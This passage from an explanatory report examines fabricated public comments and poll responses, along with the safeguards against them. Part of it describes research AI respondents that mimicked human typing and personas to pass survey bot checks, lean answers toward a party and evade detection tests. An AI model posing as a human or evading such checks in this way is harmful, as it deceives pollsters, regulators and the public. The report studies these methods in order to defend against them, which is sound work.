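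There is better evidence that officials discount real letters, though it predates ChatGPT. Three-quarters of the staff in the foundation's early survey doubted, or were unsure, whether constituents had agreed to the form messages sent in their names. Many people do sign form letters knowingly, and staff who doubt form letters in general will doubt theirs too. Neblo notes that cheap digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff. If officials extend this suspicion to individually worded letters, people who write their own will lose their advantage.

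Treating every letter with the same extra suspicion wouldn't even correct the count. Suppose an office receives 300 genuine letters for a bill and 100 against, and a sponsor adds 400 fakes against it. The opponents seem to lead by 500 to 300. If the staff give every letter half its usual weight, the totals become 250 and 150. The genuine writers lose half their influence, and the opponents still lead by the same ratio.

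Officials can also be selectively suspicious, because they have a motive to call letters fake when they disagree with them. In Washington State, for example, the list of income tax opponents included false and repeated names, but that was a poor reason to dismiss everyone else on it.

Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, told Gothamist that politicians might come to rely less on email and more on meeting people face to face. That would make it harder to invent constituents, but also harder for politicians to hear from real ones. More than 47% of respondents in Neblo's survey said that contacting a congressional office was already too difficult or took too much time, and a meeting takes longer than an email.

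## Tests of safeguards: detection, identity checks and law

A safeguard against fabricated opinion can fail by letting fake messages through or by turning real people away. An AI-text detector assesses only whether a machine wrote the message, and an identity check shows whether the named person exists. Neither shows whether the signer holds the opinion. Identity checks also make it harder to comment anonymously.

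### How investigators find accounts that act together

Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. It doesn't identify the author of a post or prove that an account is fake, but it can suggest that one operator is behind many names. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe how the usual method works:

1. List what each account did, such as the links it posted or the tweets it re-shared.
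2. Give each item a weight, which is higher when fewer accounts shared it.
3. Compare every pair of accounts and score their similarity from 0 to 1.
4. Connect similar accounts to form a network, and look for tight clusters.

In an invented example, 5,000 of 10,000 accounts post a link to a big news story and ten post a link to an obscure blog. A common formula weights each link by the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it, which gives the news story a weight of 0.7 and the blog 6.9. Two accounts that posted only these two links have a similarity of 1. If the second account had posted a different, equally obscure page instead of the blog, the similarity would be 0.7² / (0.7² + 6.9²), or about 0.01, because a link shared by half the accounts has little weight.

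Luceri and colleagues tried several versions of the method on 49 million tweets, some from ordinary users and some from accounts that Twitter had linked to operations in six countries. They scored each version by how often it ranked a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The approach used by earlier researchers, which kept only the most similar pairs, scored between 0.47 and 0.61.

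Another version combined five kinds of behaviour, ranked accounts by how many well-connected accounts they were linked to, and scored 0.84. A program trained on known examples scored 0.95, and in its most cautious setting more than 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation. But these operations ran between 2010 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and the test could include only accounts that Twitter had already caught.

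*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies a similar method to more recent posts. Out of 49,333 users with some similarity to another user, it picks out 542, in 11 clusters. Users in some clusters had posted the same text templates. Shared templates are a reason to investigate, but activists who openly agree to post the same slogan would also form a cluster.

Coordinated accounts may also be selling something rather than faking opinions. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studies 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that posted 495 million times on X in about two years, and the adjectives in its title describe those accounts.

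### Tests against campaigns written by a language model

On a real platform, nobody has a complete list of the coordinated accounts, so it is hard to know what a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by creating the coordinated accounts themselves. They took real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added 5, 10 or 20 fake channels written by a language model. The fake channels existed only in the researchers' files. Each had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing an invented claim.

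The table uses the same scale as before, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link: perfect | Posts without a link: no use |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes of one another: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
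| Similar wording | Reworded posts naming the same invented group: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive name: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing the posts by meaning worked even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This method uses a program to turn each post into a list of numbers, as Kao did with the net neutrality comments, but the program is trained to give a sentence and its translation similar numbers.

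The detector scored 0.87 on a quiet campaign of ten fake channels, each making the claim in its own voice once a day. Despite that high score, it would not be much use to an investigator. The ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included, on average, fewer than one fake. To catch eight of the ten fakes, an investigator would also have had to flag 16.6% of the 195 ordinary channels, making about 32 false accusations.

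The rate of false positives also varied between political communities. The detector flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble one another. A platform that removed every channel the detector flagged would silence some communities far more than others.

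Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation in which a language model also wrote the ordinary channels. The comparison of meaning then scored only about 0.6, because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones are. They warn that campaigns may become harder to spot as more people write with AI. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since one model wrote everything, while real people use different models and have different things to say.

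The detector also flagged many of the simulated channels that had restated the campaign's claims after picking them up. People persuaded by a campaign can look much like its members.

Real operators still tend to repeat links and hashtags, so they may be easier to catch than the planted channels. The AI agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues also re-shared more of the same posts once they knew who their teammates were. But a real operator can buy old accounts, whereas the planted channels had only two weeks of history and were written by a model well behind current ones.

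These methods have less data to use in a comment period than on a social network, because each supposed person usually writes only once and leaves no history of links and re-shares to compare. Two honest people who oppose a rule for the same reason will also write letters with similar meanings. The regulator's server records, which show whether thousands of comments came from one place, would often be better evidence than the text.

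### Confirmation emails and verified accounts

Regulations.gov, the main American site for comments on federal rules, uses reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA test. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, recommends such checks but warns that reCAPTCHA can obstruct people with impaired vision and collects some data about users. The center wants agencies to offer other ways to comment and to delete the data regularly. A CAPTCHA can slow down a program, but it doesn't identify the commenter, and one person could pass it hundreds of times a day under different names.

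An agency can email a link to the address given with a comment and accept the comment only after the address's owner clicks it. This check would have disrupted the broadband industry's 2017 campaign, because many of its comments carried the real email addresses of people who knew nothing about them. The lead generators could have used addresses they controlled instead, at some extra cost. The Californian student already had addresses from a website that generates throwaway accounts, so he could have written a program to click the links.

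Confirmation emails do little harm to honest commenters, apart from those who have no email or miss the message. They also warn people whose names someone has misused, if the address submitted with the comment is really theirs.

The reliability of a verified account depends on what the platform checks. Someone creating fake accounts can pass a phone-code check for about ten cents, and a badge that anyone can buy is evidence only of payment. Checking a passport is much stricter, but it leaves the platform with a record that could expose a dissident or a whistleblower.

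Even a strict identity check cannot show who is using the account. Companies that recruit online survey participants have dealt with this problem for years. The psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identification numbers for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Prolific, another recruitment company, advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the ID checks could not establish whether participants had written their own answers.

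### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a way to prove that someone is a real person without revealing which person. In a comment period, it might work like this:

1. A woman visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is real and doesn't already have its credential.
2. The issuer puts one credential on her phone.
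3. When she comments, her phone sends the agency a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
4. The agency sees a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she uses its site but is different on every other site.

The agency can therefore reject a second comment made with the same credential, but it can't find out her name, even if it compares records with the issuer. This protects anonymity far better than a passport check. It also makes it much harder to invent people, since each one needs a credential.

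The limit applies to each issuer separately. If an agency accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to comment five times. Relying on a single issuer prevents this but lets that issuer decide who can take part. People without a suitable phone or identity papers would need another way to comment, and so would foreigners and companies, who can also comment on American rules.

People can also lend or sell their credentials. Suppose they rent them out for $5 per comment. Ten thousand comments that cost $2.50 to write would then cost $50,000 to submit. Broadband for America's $4.2 million would have bought 840,000 comments, about a tenth of the 8.5 million it got. That would be a big improvement, but still a lot of false supporters. The $5 price is a guess, because there seems to be no published test of these credentials in a real comment period.

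Any requirement to prove one's identity conflicts to some extent with the right to speak anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not punish a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. California's open-meeting law for local government also lets people comment under an alias. Someone who wants to criticise her employer or the local police may reasonably refuse to comment if an official can look up her name. Credentials largely meet that objection, provided people trust the cryptography and the issuer.

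### California's ban on AI-made participants

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. No legislator voted against the final version in either house. SB 1159 does three main things:

- It says that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast.
- It bans anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human being contacted or appeared before a government agency.
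- It lets people use AI for their own dealings with those agencies, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The first provision may change little, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway. The ban matters more, but it depends on how a letter was written as well as whose name is on it. A sponsor who uses a language model to write 20,000 letters in stolen names breaks this law, but one who pays people to write them or copies a template does not, even though the people whose names he stole are no better off.

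That distinction could be decisive in the case that helped inspire the bill, because CiviClick denies using AI in the campaign against the gas heater rules. If that is true, the ban would not have applied even if somebody had misused all 20,000 names. New York penalised the lead generators in the net neutrality case without having to show that anyone had used AI. California's ban specifies no penalty or enforcer, so it is hard to say how much it will deter anyone.

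The law doesn't stop a company from secretly paying for a letter drive among real people, although its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said in his office's *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward* that "Public comment is not for sale in California". The law also doesn't clearly cover a letter that names a real person but reverses her opinion, like the one Influent's software drafted for Rachel Antell.

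### The objections

Two groups opposed the bill: Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, and the First Amendment Coalition, which promotes open government. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could hardly decide accurately without intruding on commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore that person's comment or records request.

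The coalition also pointed out that reporters and researchers often send the same request to agencies across the state, and might sensibly use AI to do it. Both groups said the new problems resembled the older ones and agencies already had ways to deal with them. For example, agencies can ask someone to narrow an excessive request for records.

They raised these objections before legislators added the ban and the protection for people who use AI themselves. That protection answers part of the complaint, particularly for people with disabilities who need AI to write. But a reporter who sends 400 requests in a day might still exceed "ordinary participation". The law doesn't define that term or provide an appeal for someone an agency mistakes for a machine. The Brennan Center had recommended notice and a chance to appeal before an agency disregards a comment as fraudulent, and California would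 have done better to include both.

### The authorised tools don't cover text

SB 1159 lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. The definition of the tool comes from the state's AI Transparency Act, which another law, SB 1000, amended on the same day. According to the wording published by CalMatters (2026), AI companies must offer a tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording, but the definition doesn't mention text.

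The authorised tools therefore can't check an emailed comment, the kind of message at issue in the Los Angeles and Bay Area cases. They might help with a recorded video of a fake witness, if the agency guesses which company's system made it. Even then, the hidden marks may not survive, because compressing a file can defeat some marking methods, as the sponsor of SB 1000 acknowledged in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

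The Transparency Act leaves out text, though an earlier draft included it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The omission spares AI companies a duty they would have struggled to meet, because anyone can reword a paragraph. SB 1159 doesn't forbid agencies from trying commercial AI-text detectors, but it sets no accuracy standard for them.

### Other rules

California's earlier bot law, in force since 2019, bans passing off a bot as a person to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it does not cover bot-written comments on an air-quality rule.

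The Administrative Conference of the United States took a gentler approach in its 2021 recommendations to federal agencies, suggesting software to group duplicate comments and a way for people to ask an agency to remove a comment sent in their name or take their name off it. Taking off the name is sensible because it keeps any useful argument and removes the false supporter. But the recommendations are only advice, and people can make these requests only if they find out that someone has used their name.

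The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of existing systems more time to add the marks.

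| Rule | A machine-written comment from an invented person | A human-written comment in a stolen name |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | Not covered unless it is meant to sell something or sway an election | Not covered |
| Administrative Conference's advice (2021) | Software may group it with near-copies | The person named can ask for its removal |
| SB 1159 (2026) | Banned | Not covered |
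| EU AI Act (2024) | The AI company must mark the text; a private letter probably needs no label | Not covered |

### Polls, and the AI that answered them

An official who wants to know how many people support a proposal can poll a random sample instead of counting letters. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while 40,000 comments have no meaningful margin because their writers chose to take part. In the Washington State tax dispute, the sign-ins and the polls gave opposite results.

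Many polls, however, use people who signed up online to answer surveys for money, and a language model can sign up too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test whether the usual checks would catch it. The program gave each of its personas an age, education, income and home state, and kept a record of its earlier answers. It typed one key at a time, with occasional mistakes.

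Survey companies ask trick questions to catch bots and people who aren't reading. Westwood's AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Some questions try to expose machines by asking for something few humans can do, such as reciting the Constitution. The AI respondent declined 97.7% of those requests. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it did so while still reporting its persona's own party.

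He then calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers per poll would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The number is small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fake answers for the other candidate reverse it. Reversing a 60% to 40% lead in a poll of the same size would take more than 320.

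Westwood did not show that his AI could get into a commercial survey panel and stay there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues make this their main objection in *Reply to Westwood* (2026). They argue that passing one set of questions isn't enough, because panels track people's devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply, and two of its authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which recruits such panels. The objection is still a good one. If a poll draws 1,500 people from a panel of 100,000, someone who wants 50 fakes in the sample needs about 3,300 fake members.

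### How many respondents are machines?

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests for AI to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five tests that detected commercial AI agents but that real people seldom failed. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on a version of Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in answers, so the failure rates don't show exactly how many respondents were machines.

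The best test looked at how people typed, which fits the finding in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Text alone is a weaker sign. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors did little better than guessing when an AI took on a whole persona. However, a regulator couldn't simply adopt the typing test, because plenty of honest people write a comment in a word processor and paste it into the form.

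Zhang and colleagues also challenged experts to build agents that would evade their tests. The tests detected all six agents whose designers had not seen them. A seventh designer knew the tests and could practise on them, and they never detected the finished agent. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers conclude that such an agent couldn't make money.

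That should ease worries about people who cheat for the fee, but not about political sponsors. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers needed to change the result of the least close of Westwood's polls would have cost a sponsor $324. Getting enough accounts into the panel is the bigger obstacle.

### Choosing the people first

A pollster can avoid most fabricated responses by choosing whom to ask. In an address-based survey, the pollster writes to homes drawn at random from a postal list, so nobody can volunteer. The United States has roughly 130 million households. If a pollster writes to 5,000 of them, a fabricator who controls 1,000 addresses has about a 4% chance of receiving even one letter.

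Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to his attack. *Public opinion trends in American society* adds that the concern almost disappears when an interviewer meets the respondent in person, as in two long-running American surveys. A person chosen at random could still have ChatGPT fill in an online form, but that would affect one person's answers rather than add thousands of invented people.

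Random-sample polls take longer and cost more than online panels, and many people don't respond. They also work badly for obscure subjects. Most Americans have probably never considered whether a 401(k) plan should hold private equity, so a poll would record answers they made up on the spot. Regulators also can't learn from multiple-choice answers that a deadline is unworkable for small firms. Comments are better for that, and an agency that reads them for arguments and uses polls to measure public opinion has less reason to care how many letters arrive.

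Citizens' panels try to get considered opinions from a random sample. Organisers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and region, and pay for them to meet. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, discuss the question and vote. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

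A fabricator would find it hard to place an invented person on a panel that meets face to face in a hotel over several weekends. But a panel costs too much for most regulations, its members give up a lot of time, and 99 people make a small sample. A panel also depends on honest recruitment. In 2018 the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter from a polling company had filled seven replacement places through personal contacts instead of by random selection.
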